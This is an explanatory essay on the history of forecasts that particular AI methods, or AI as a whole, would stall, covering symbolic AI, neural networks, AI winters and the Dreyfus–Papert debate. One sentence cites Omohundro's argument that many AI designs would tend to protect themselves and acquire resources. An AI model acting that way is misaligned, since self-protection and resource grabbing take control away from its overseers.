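# Forecasts that one approach to AI would stall, and forecasts that AI as a whole would stall

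## The main approaches to AI and what counts as a stall

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that otherwise take human intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. The name dates from 1955, when the mathematician John McCarthy proposed a workshop on the subject at Dartmouth College for the following summer. Almost from the start, critics have forecast that progress would stop. Some thought that one way of building AI, such as writing programs that follow hand-written rules, would stop producing advances. Others thought that machines would not get far by any method. A common view today is that critics of single methods have usually been right and critics of AI as a whole have usually been wrong. Judging that view requires some knowledge of the methods and of the different kinds of events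 that people have called a stall.

### How each approach works

An approach, or paradigm, is a shared way of building AI systems. Eight approaches matter for the history of these forecasts, and some are special cases of others.

Symbolic AI represents the world in explicit symbols, which the computer manipulates by rules that people wrote. A chess program, for example, holds the position as a list of pieces and squares, generates the legal moves and the replies to each, and searches the resulting tree for a line that ends well. Programs used the same method to prove theorems and plan a robot's route. Its weakness is that the search grows exponentially with each step. With thirty choices at each step, looking six steps ahead means searching 30⁶, or 729 million, positions. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that a general-purpose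 system of this sort would run out of time and memory long before it reached a sensible decision. Students of Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, therefore worked in "microworlds", artificial settings small enough to search.

The single-layer perceptron works without written rules. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the most famous one, the Mark I, in the late 1950s with US Navy funding. A 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs, according to Haigh's later column *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). Each output unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and switches on if the sum passes a threshold, θ. In symbols, it gives 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise. Training uses examples with known answers, and after each wrong answer the weights shift slightly towards values that would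 have made it right. One layer of weights can pick out only a limited range of patterns, as Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a 1969 book.

Multilayer networks put one or more "hidden" layers of units between input and output. That removes the limit, but a wrong answer no longer shows which of the many weights needs changing. As the Stanford computer scientist Manning (2026) points out in *History of Natural Language Processing*, the on-off threshold has no slope, so a small change in a weight usually gives no sign of whether the result got better or worse. Researchers replaced the threshold with a smooth curve. Back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated in *Nature* in 1986, then uses calculus to work backwards from the error at the output and find how much each weight contributed to it. The program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the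 error and goes on to the next example.

Symbolic AI used hand-written grammars to process language. A linguist writes rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". The program uses these rules and a dictionary to break a sentence into a tree, then applies further rules to turn the tree into something it can act on. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for a 1971 thesis, took typed English commands about toy blocks on a simulated table and worked out what the pronouns referred to. Outside such a small world, ambiguity becomes unmanageable. Haigh remembers two examples from a student class: "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To parse both correctly, a program needs the information that fruit flies exist and time flies do not, and nobody managed to write down enough such information.

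An expert system applies written rules to one narrow trade. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into if-then rules, loaded them into a general inference program and ran test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced it back through the chain of rules to find what needed to change. Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group built the blood-infection program MYCIN, believed that a few hundred well-chosen rules would equal a professional's judgement. XCON, which turned customers' orders for DEC's computers into factory configurations, started with 480 rules, and DEC claimed that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989, Haigh reports, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, an expense few other companies could afford.

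Statistical learning replaces written rules with counts from data. From the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM built speech recognisers on estimates of how likely one word is to follow another. The group drew these estimates from a large body of text that included 100 million words of legal documents from IBM's own antitrust defence. Manning's lecture illustrates the method with the misspelling in "versatile acress whose", where the writer could have meant "actress" or "across". In the data, "actress" follows "versatile" with probability 0.0019, and "whose" follows "actress" with probability 0.0043, which multiply to about 8.2 × 10⁻⁶. For "across", the two probabilities are 0.000092 and 0.000026, and the product is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. The program picks "actress" because its product is about 3,400 times larger, and it does so without a definition of the word.

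Deep learning uses the same multilayer network as before, with more layers, far more data and faster chips. Its best-known early success came in 2012 in ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that AlexNet, a network by Hinton and two students, had an error rate of 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Speech recognition improved just as fast. On one test in Manning's lecture, the older statistical method got 27.4 percent of words wrong, a deep network from 2012 got 18.5 percent wrong, and one from 2017 got 8.0 percent.

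Large language models are deep networks that learn by predicting text. The training program hides the next word of a passage, has the model predict it, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights by back-propagation. It repeats this billions of times. The text supplies the answers, so no one needs to label it. Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, argues that grammar, shades of word meaning and facts about the world all help with prediction, so a model that gets good at it learns a good deal of each. Since 2018 most such models have used a design called the transformer. For every word, it computes how much attention to give each of the other words, forms a weighted average of their representations, and passes the result to the next layer, which repeats the process. The largest models can take on a new task from a plain description or a few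 examples.

### When each approach led

The years in the table are approximate, and for language they mostly follow Manning's eras. Two of the approaches listed as having led, the perceptron and the early multilayer networks, did so only among people who worked on networks. Haigh describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s.

| Approach | Years in the lead | What it did well | What took its place |
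|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI (search and logic) | 1956 to the late 1980s | Proofs, board games, planning in small artificial worlds | Statistical learning |
| Single-layer perceptron | Late 1950s to 1969 | Sorting simple images after training | Symbolic AI at first; multilayer networks much later |
| Hand-written grammars | 1970 to 1992 | Questions and commands on one narrow subject | Statistical learning |
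| Expert systems | About 1980 to the late 1980s | Routine decisions in one trade | Ordinary business software, often with the same kind of rules under a new name |
| Multilayer networks | 1986 to about 2011 | Reading handwritten digits on cheques and envelopes | Deep learning |
| Statistical learning | 1993 to 2012 | Speech recognition, translation, spelling | Deep learning |
| Deep learning | 2012 onwards | Images, speech, translation, the board game Go | Nothing so far |
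| Large language models | 2018 onwards | Writing, translating and answering questions on almost any subject | Nothing so far |

A table makes the succession of approaches look more orderly than it was. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes decades in which the symbolic camp mocked and ostracised neural network researchers, before neural networks overtook symbolic AI. Elaine Rich's 1983 AI textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Computer scientists saw them as an old, discredited idea in the late 1970s, but as a new and exciting one in the mid-1990s.

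### Stalled capability, lost money and missed deadlines

Strictly, an approach stalls when its progress in capability on a stated set of tasks stops, or nearly stops, short of a stated level. By 2017 many entrants in the ImageNet contest had error rates of about 5 percent, and the organisers closed it down. Scores stopped improving only because the task was more or less finished, so this was not a stall. SHRDLU comes closer to one. Researchers hoped that its techniques would lead to programs that understood English in general, but the techniques never did. Winograd later admitted that the program did not work reliably even in its world of blocks.

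An AI winter is a sharp fall in funding and interest, which is different from a stall. The phrase comes from a 1984 conference panel. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) describes a worst case in which military projects collapse, start-ups fail, large companies lose interest and researchers hurriedly rename their work. Drew McDermott, who chaired the panel, thought this unlikely. By the end of the 1980s much of it was happening, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999.

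Capability kept rising during the AI winter. IBM's 1984 speech recogniser had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and needed a mainframe running overnight to process each sentence; by the end of the 1990s, an ordinary home computer could take continuous dictation. Chess has a longer record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* shows fairly regular progress in the rating of the best program from 1984 to 2018, with one notable jump in 2008 and no pause during the AI winter. AI Impacts' summary of an earlier study puts the average gain over four decades at around fifty points a year on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength. A player rated fifty Elo points above an opponent scores about 57 percent of the available game points.

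Faster chips, which the computer industry would have built anyway, account for part of that rise. The earlier study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), estimated that gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from better hardware. A cut in AI funding therefore leaves hardware progress largely untouched. Chess and speech are evidence that capability can grow while funding shrinks, but they don't show that funding makes no difference.

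Investment in AI can also grow while its methods stay the same. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article from near the height of the expert-systems boom. In it, Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale argued that the new products ran largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. On the 1984 panel, Schank complained that fewer and fewer people were working on the hard problems. The industry kept growing for several more years, reaching billions of dollars by 1988.

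A missed deadline shows less than either. It shows that progress was slower than somebody expected, but that person may have been wildly optimistic, and the work may be late rather than halted. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. None was, but chess programs kept improving. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to redesign itself would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Schank told the panel that when a colleague warned him a decade earlier that he was promising too much, he replied that he could do it all in ten years, which he had not done.

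### The early 1970s, decline or boom

Confusing a stall in one approach with a stall in AI as a whole is most misleading for the early 1970s. In the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig title the years 1966 to 1973 "A dose of reality". Nilsson (2009) calls roughly 1975 to 1985 a boom in *Boomtimes*, a chapter of his history of the field. Muehlhauser presents both accounts and adds the recollection of the computer designer Danny Hillis, who found MIT's AI laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" as a freshman in 1974 and saw the problems begin to look harder only a few years later.

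The dates resolve part of the disagreement, because the textbook's bad years end two years before Nilsson's good ones begin. But many popular accounts, including *IEEE Spectrum*'s, do conflict with Nilsson's, because they place a "first AI winter" in the 1970s, overlapping the start of the boom. Russell and Norvig cite specific losses. A US advisory committee found in 1966 that machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and was not in immediate prospect, and the government cancelled funding for machine translation. Funding for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing after Minsky and Papert's book, and the Lighthill report of 1973 gave the British government grounds to cut AI research at most universities. Nilsson grants that basic research had difficulties, but argues that the promise of useful applications kept up overall funding from government and industry.

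Membership figures support Nilsson. Haigh reports in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh attributes the gloomier story to trouble at a few famous laboratories. In 1973 Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from paying for work without a direct military use, and the people who lost their easy contracts also gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Membership figures measure interest in AI, so they are weak evidence about budgets and no evidence about what the programs could do.

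The record on capability is mixed. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter, dates work on MYCIN from 1972 to 1980, so narrow programs were plainly getting better. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, judged that a generally intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than at the end of the 1960s. Expectations had already fallen by then. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 42 percent thought they would take more than fifty.

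The early 1970s seem best described as a time of missed deadlines and, in some places, severe cuts. Word-by-word machine translation had stalled, and so had the effort to build one reasoning program for every problem, but the number of people in the field as a whole grew each year.

A critic who wrote in those years that AI would stall could have meant a type of program, a laboratory's grant, someone else's overdue promise, or every machine that anyone would ever build. The same forecast could be right on one reading and wrong on another, so anyone judging it first needs to establish what the critic expected to stop.

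## The two kinds of forecast defined

The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* defines technology forecasting to include predicting when a machine or technique will arrive and how well it will perform. A critic who expects AI to stall predicts that some level of performance will not arrive. Checking such a prediction later requires knowing its scope, bar, horizon and reason. The scope is the range of methods or machines it covers. The bar is the task or level of performance they are predicted not to reach. The horizon is the period in question, which may end on a fixed date or never end. The reason is the expected cause of the stall, such as the exponential growth of search, which held back the early symbolic programs.

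An optimistic forecast by the mathematician Alan Turing shows how exact a bar and a horizon can be. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of picking correctly after five minutes. A critic could have predicted that no computer would do this by 2000, and anyone could have checked that forecast when the year came.

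### The two forms

A paradigm-bound forecast has this form: approach M will not reach level L by date D.

A field-wide forecast has this form: no approach, known or unknown, will reach level L by date D.

Each kind of forecast is a prediction that no system built with any method in a set S, the forecast's scope, will reach L by D. S contains only M in a paradigm-bound forecast and every method in a field-wide one, including methods nobody has thought of yet. A single success with a method in S refutes the forecast, while success with other methods has no bearing on it. A field-wide critic is therefore committed to a paradigm-bound forecast about every approach, and could be wrong about any of them.

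Suppose a critic had forecast in 2010 that no speech recogniser would get fewer than 10 percent of words wrong by the end of 2017 on the test that Manning's lecture describes. The deep network that got 8.0 percent wrong in 2017 would have refuted this forecast. If the critic had written "no speech recogniser of the older statistical kind", the same result would not have counted against it.

Even if every machine fails on some question, there may be no question on which all machines fail. Turing discussed a result in mathematical logic that some people took as a limit on machine intelligence: any given digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or never answer them. He pointed out that a different machine may answer a question that the first one cannot. No single machine can answer every question of this type, but Turing knew of no proof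 that a person could either.

### Scopes between one approach and all machines

A critic can also choose a scope wider than one approach and narrower than everything.

| Scope | A success that would refute the forecast | A success that would not |
|---|---|---|
| One architecture, such as the single-layer perceptron | A perceptron with one layer of weights | A network with hidden layers |
| A family of methods, such as all neural networks | A network of any design, including a large language model | A program that follows hand-written rules |
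| All programs on digital computers | Any program, whether people wrote its rules or it learned from data | A machine of another kind, such as one made of living nerve cells |
| All machines | Anything that people build | Nothing that people build |

Even "all machines" has to be defined. Turing first wanted to allow machines built with any engineering technique. But he realized that biologists might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, and he did not want to call that building a thinking machine, so he allowed only digital computers.

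Turing argued that the restriction to digital computers is not severe, because with enough storage and speed they can imitate any machine that moves in steps between separate states. A forecast about all digital computers thus covers every approach that has led AI so far, along with any future program. It is not strictly field-wide, because it leaves open the possibility that other hardware might succeed. Dreyfus (1965) left this possibility open in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that significant progress in some areas must await "computers of an entirely different sort". But since such a forecast applies to any new idea in programming, for most purposes it belongs with the field-wide ones.

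People easily slip from a narrow claim to a broad one. Turing imagined a man who has seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each useful for only one purpose, and who concludes that machines in general must be like that. Turing thought many of the limits such a man had noticed came from the very small storage of the machines of the day. Turing himself asked whether any "imaginable" computer would do well at the imitation game, regardless of what existing ones could do.

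### How Armstrong and Sotala classify predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, sort predictions about AI into four types:

- Timelines and outcome predictions give dates for milestones, as Turing's forecast does.
- Scenarios state what will follow if some condition holds, for example that human-level AI which is cheap to run and easy to copy will cause mass unemployment.
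- Plans state that a course of action will work, for example that people can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
- Issues and metastatements include problems with "some or all" approaches, arguments that AI is impossible, and statements about the whole field.

They also list six methods of prediction: causal models, trends extended without a known cause, comparison with similar cases, philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. The list is useful for identifying the reason behind a forecast.

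The scheme has no category for scope. A forecast with a date goes under timelines and one without a date usually goes under issues and metastatements, so both categories mix criticisms of one method with criticisms of AI as a whole. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, apply the scheme to five well-known cases and put three of them under issues and metastatements. One is Dreyfus's criticism of AI. Another is the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program which behaves exactly like a person would still understand nothing. The third is Steve Omohundro's argument that many AI designs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, which is not about a limit on capability.

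Armstrong and colleagues extract one forecast from Searle's 1980 article that is clearly limited to a single paradigm, namely that the proponents of symbolic AI "will not succeed with their approach". They count it as correct because researchers moved away from symbolic AI. This is weak support, since researchers can leave an approach that is still improving if another looks better or pays better. The forecast also has no deadline or criterion for success, so it is hard to say what success would have been.

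The figures in the earlier paper do not show whether a predictor was thinking of one approach to AI or of all of them, because they record only one year per person. Armstrong and Sotala had a database of 257 predictions and reduced each of the 95 with timelines to the year in which the predictor expected human-level AI. If someone had given a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged. This procedure makes the dates comparable but obscures which level of AI each person was predicting.

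Their advice on turning a vague argument into a testable prediction is more useful here. They recommend finding its most reasonable empirical version, without exaggerating an opponent's claim or narrowing one's own. Bruce Edmonds, for example, argued that no intelligence can do better than average in every circumstance. That limit would still allow a program to outperform every human in every situation a human will ever face.

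### Three claims that resemble stall forecasts

A forecast that progress will be slow is easily mistaken for a stall forecast of either kind. Suppose that a chess program is 500 Elo points below the world champion and gains 50 points a year, roughly the long-run average. If the champion gets no better, the program will catch up in ten years. A forecast that it won't catch up within five years can come true without any stall. A forecast that it won't catch up within fifty years implies an average gain of less than ten points a year, a fifth of the old rate, which is close to a stall. A stall forecast therefore has to extend well past the date when the current trend would reach the target. Many tasks have no such scale, and for those the critic must at least give a reason why progress should level off. Saying that "we are still a long way from machines that understand language" only describes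 how much progress remains to be made.

Another claim is that machines can never really think, whatever they do. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Searle accepted that a computer might one day behave in every way like a person. Armstrong and colleagues point out that his argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, so nothing a machine does could refute it. Turing suspected that most people who argued as Jefferson did would accept a test of whether a machine could discuss its sonnet and defend its choice of words. Anyone who accepts such a test has moved from a claim about consciousness to a forecast that machines will not pass it.

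A prediction that investors will leave is about funding rather than capability. Investors can leave while capability grows, as they did in the AI winter of the late 1980s, or stay while an approach stalls. A critic may expect a stall to drive investors away, or a loss of investment to cause a stall, but needs to forecast the two separately.

### The escape test

The escape test determines whether a forecast is paradigm-bound, meaning confined to one approach. A forecast is paradigm-bound if success by a different method would not refute it, because the critic has left other methods as an escape route. If such success would refute the forecast, then it applies to more than one approach.

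The table applies the test to five statements. The one about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, comes from notes Ada Lovelace published in 1843. The one about deep learning is the title of a 2022 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The other three are illustrations.

| Statement | Would success by another method refute it? | What the critic must add |
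|---|---|---|
| "Hand-written grammars will not produce publishable translations by 1990." | No | The languages, the kind of text, and who decides what is publishable |
| "No machine of any kind will beat the world chess champion before 1997." | Yes | Whether one game is enough or the machine must win a match |
| "Deep learning is hitting a wall." | Probably not | Which systems count as deep learning, a test, a score and a date |
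| "Computers will never translate well." | Yes, if "computers" has its ordinary meaning | Which machines and programs, which languages, and how good "well" is |
| "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions to originate anything." | Unclear | Whether the engine may have more storage and any program, and what counts as originating |

A forecast with a clear scope can still be too ambiguous to score. IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the chess champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the match, and it won their second match in May 1997. The chess forecast is wrong if "beat" means winning a game but right if it means winning a match.

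The statement about deep learning has the opposite problem, because it names a fairly clear method but sets no clear bar. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits". Scaling means training larger networks on more data. He recommended hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI, so a hybrid's success would not refute him. He wrote that larger models had begun to falter on qualities including truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, but he set no score or date, and the word "may" makes the sentence hard for any result to refute. A reader of Marcus's newsletter later cited GPT-4, released a year after the essay, as a significant advance on GPT-3. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as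 broad as a person's. The essay partly supports this reading, since it compares current systems with a science-fiction robot housekeeper. GPT-4 is strong evidence against a forecast of no further progress, but much weaker evidence against a forecast about AGI. Anyone could score a forecast such as "No network improved only by adding data, size and computing power will score above 80 percent on this test by the end of 2027."

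"Computers will never translate well" is even less specific. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues judged that digital machines could translate most passages at least understandably. That refutes the forecast if "well" means understandably, but not if it means well enough to print without corrections. A critic in 1970 could have made a more specific forecast: "No program on a digital computer, by any method, will before 2000 translate Russian physics papers into English that physicists rate as highly as a human translator's."

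Lovelace's statement appears to concern one machine, Babbage's engine. The physicist Douglas Hartree read it that way in 1949, and thought it did not rule out later electronic equipment that could learn. Turing agreed, but added that the engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, it could have imitated any learning machine that works in separate steps. On Hartree's reading, the success of a modern computer does not refute the statement. If Lovelace had meant the engine with any program and unlimited storage, her statement would amount to a forecast about all digital computers.

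### Two critics in 1970

Two hypothetical critics, Adams and Baker, both publish the sentence "Computers will never read handwriting" in 1970. Adams has watched programmers write rules for loops and strokes, and has seen the rules fail on each new person's handwriting. Baker believes that reading takes a lifetime of human experience, which no machine will ever have. About twenty years later, a multilayer network learns from examples to read the digits on cheques.

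If digits count as handwriting, the network refutes Baker's belief. It lends some support to Adams's, because its builders succeeded by giving up hand-written rules. But readers cannot tell this from the sentence Adams and Baker published, so Baker can now say that he meant hand-written rules all along.

To prevent this, Adams would have had to write something like "No program that relies on rules written by people will read strangers' handwritten digits with fewer than one error in a hundred by 2000, though a machine that learns from examples might." Baker would have had to use the same error rate and date, but write "no machine, by any method, including methods that nobody has invented". It was reasonable to expect this in 1970. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two early schools of AI, one built on logic and problem solving and the other on learning and statistics. Rosenblatt's perceptron was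 also more than ten years old, so Adams knew, or could easily have found out, that machines that learn might be an exception.

Real critics often wrote only the short sentence. The fairest way to score such a sentence is to read it with the rest of the text from the same time and ignore what its author said about it later. If Adams's article discusses only hand-written rules, her argument supports a paradigm-bound forecast even though her sentence is about all computers. A judge can then record that the sentence failed and the argument held up. The judge should also decide the scope before looking at the outcome. Otherwise, the judge may be tempted to classify forecasts that came true as criticisms of one method and those that failed as criticisms of all AI, and that sorting alone would make critics of single methods look right and critics of the whole field look wrong.

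## Hubert Dreyfus on rule-following programs and digital computers

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote the best-known early forecast that AI would stall. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus through Stuart to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. RAND published his evaluation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in December 1965. The title compares AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Readers still disagree about whether the paper criticises programs that follow hand-written rules or makes a forecast about every program on a digital computer.

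### Simon's predictions and the signs of stagnation

Dreyfus began with the 1957 talk in which Simon predicted that within ten years computers would produce a chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics would value. Simon also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them, by then. He added that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future".

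With two years to go, Dreyfus reviewed four fields and found a similar pattern: early success with simple tasks, then large claims, then unexpected difficulties. In games, Arthur Samuel's draughts (checkers) program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs did badly. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a reduced six-by-six board. A program that Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote for the full board lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Dreyfus wrote that after nine years of work, the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a bigger board.

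Problem solving had started well too. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, by the same three researchers, proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, solved puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. But by 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs remained unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved school geometry theorems, wrongly predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

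Five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in the decade after Anthony Oettinger built the first mechanical dictionary. Oettinger later called the outlook "grim". Pattern recognition programs could read hand-sent Morse code and hand-printed letters, but most of them depended on features that a programmer had picked out. One researcher promised in 1957 that in about two years a machine would read a whole printed page at a glance. In 1963 Oettinger could foresee machines that read typewritten pages, but none that could handle the varied type and layout of print.

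Most of this is evidence of missed deadlines. The claim about chess comes closest to describing a stall, and it soon went out of date. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) describes how Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. The program beat Dreyfus soundly. SIGART's newsletter printed the game with a line from the RAND paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus objected that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

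That defence reads the sentence fairly, but it weakens the argument Dreyfus built on it. He used the poor state of chess programs as evidence that "the boundary may be near". Papert argued that if a program that played decent tournament chess was a significant advance, the evidence had misled Dreyfus about where the boundary lay. If it was not, Papert argued, the boundary might lie beyond what most people can do, and such a boundary would give researchers little reason to give up.

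Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, explained the slow progress differently. He argued that the early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. The experiments were small, often one person's work on a shared computer. The problem with machines that read print was mainly economic, because they had to cost less per word than a typist, and by 1968 several dozen kinds were on sale. Dreyfus had contrasted their slow development with the rapid progress of the moon project, whose budget, Papert noted, was some 10,000 times as large. These points weaken the evidence of stagnation in chess and print reading, but they do much less to explain the slow progress in translation, which had received plenty of money.

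### The three abilities

Dreyfus thought that all these difficulties arose because a program that searches through possibilities soon has too many to examine. People face the same problems without being overwhelmed, which he attributed to three abilities that the programs lacked.

Dreyfus called the first fringe consciousness, meaning taking account of things without attending to them, as when someone notices a clock only once it stops ticking. His main example is a chess player who, asked to think aloud, remarks that an opposing rook is undefended and then works through the moves that might exploit it. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers far fewer than a hundred positions for each move, so this player can hardly have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus concluded that players first "zero in" on a promising area and only then "count out" the possible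 moves. Simon attributed the zeroing in to an unconscious search using good rules of thumb. Dreyfus asked why anyone who could search that way quickly and accurately would switch to slow, conscious calculation at that point.

The second ability is telling what is essential to a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had improved their problem solver by making it plan in outline before it filled in the details. They divided its twelve logical operations into eight "essential" ones, such as reducing "P or P" to "P", and four "inessential" ones, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program then planned using only the essential operations. Dreyfus pointed out that the researchers had made this division themselves before the programming began, so the program was relying on their insight.

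Ambiguity tolerance, the third ability, lets people make a meaning as precise as the situation needs. "Stand near me" might mean within a few inches when said to a child in a crowd, and within a mile when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. No list of definitions covers every case, but people understand the phrase because they know what the speaker is trying to do. Dreyfus thought that recognising a face or an unfamiliar painting by Cézanne took all three abilities at once. Members of a family may look alike without sharing any single feature, so a program with a fixed list of features would miss some of them.

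Papert replied that how thinking feels to people is weak evidence of how a machine must work to get the same result. He also corrected a factual error Dreyfus had made about the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus had written that a machine scanning the figure point by point would register the lines as equal. Papert reported that some existing programs erred in the same direction as people do. To recognise a line, a program has to examine the space around it, and what is there can cause errors.

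The two men disagreed less on the main point than their tone suggests. Dreyfus conceded that digital computers might process the same information "in their own way", and that nobody could say in advance how much clever shortcuts would achieve. His three abilities describe how people avoid a difficulty, but he needed a further argument to show that machines could not avoid it by other means.

### Infinite facts, regress and circularity

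He found three, all about the information a program receives. He argued that a digital computer can handle only separate, unambiguous items, and that everyday life does not come in that form.

Dreyfus's argument from infinite facts uses the example of betting on a horse race. Age, jockey and past performance are usually enough to go on, and a machine using them might do better than the average tipster. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checks every fact that might matter will never finish, while one that leaves some out will sometimes miss the decisive fact and do worse than an intelligent person.

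The regress begins with a program that has to solve an ill-defined problem. The program needs a plan to avoid trying everything, and planning requires identifying which facts and operations are essential. If a second program identifies them, it also needs a way to tell what is essential, and so on without end, unless a programmer steps in. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they start from a vague sense that something is wrong and find out what they need as they act.

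The third argument is that a word gets its meaning from its context and the context gets its meaning from the words, so a computer has to settle the meaning of every word before it can settle the meaning of any. Dreyfus found the same circle in chess, where a program needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on things like the threat of a forced mate, and defining those requires knowing which pieces are in danger.

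Papert's most decisive reply is his answer to the circle. Mutual dependence may make a calculation long or difficult, but it does not make it impossible. In the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, each unknown depends on the other, yet adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Programmers also routinely define a thing in terms of itself. The factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and this definition works because the factorial of 0 is defined separately as 1.

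Papert replied to the argument about infinite facts that anyone who bets on horses also overlooks allergies. A machine that sometimes fails where an intelligent person succeeds shares that weakness with every person. Papert accused Dreyfus of comparing machines with an imaginary human being who never misses anything. His reply refutes the claim of impossibility but leaves a serious practical problem, because a program still has to find the relevant facts among millions without examining each one. Dreyfus (1992) stated the practical problem better in *What Computers Still Can't Do*. The more facts a symbolic program has about a situation, the longer it takes to find the ones it needs, whereas a person who knows more usually finds them faster.

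The regress stops once the information about what is essential comes from something other than another program. Dreyfus assumed that it had to come from a programmer, but it can also come from examples. AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, contained a neural network that had learned which moves deserved attention from about 30 million positions in human games, without anyone writing down what made those moves deserve it. The regress is therefore a good argument against programs that receive all their knowledge as rules, but not against programs that learn.

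### The four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus turned these arguments into a forecast by dividing intelligent activity into four areas. The table gives the gist of his own.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter | Memory games, mazes solved by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Success |
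| Simple formal | The rules are explicit and the calculation is manageable | Nim, draughts, proofs in mathematics for which a general procedure exists, reading a typed page | Success |
| Complex formal | The rules are explicit, but there are too many possibilities to work through | Chess, Go, proofs in mathematics for which no general procedure exists, complex patterns in noise | Success only to a small extent |
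| Non-formal | Meaning depends on a context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles, ill-defined problems, translation of ordinary language, varied and distorted patterns | Failure |

Dreyfus complained that most AI researchers treated intelligence as a continuum, so that success with logic puzzles was a step towards understanding English. He thought these areas were separate, and that success in one gave no reason to expect success in another. He compared such researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards the moon.

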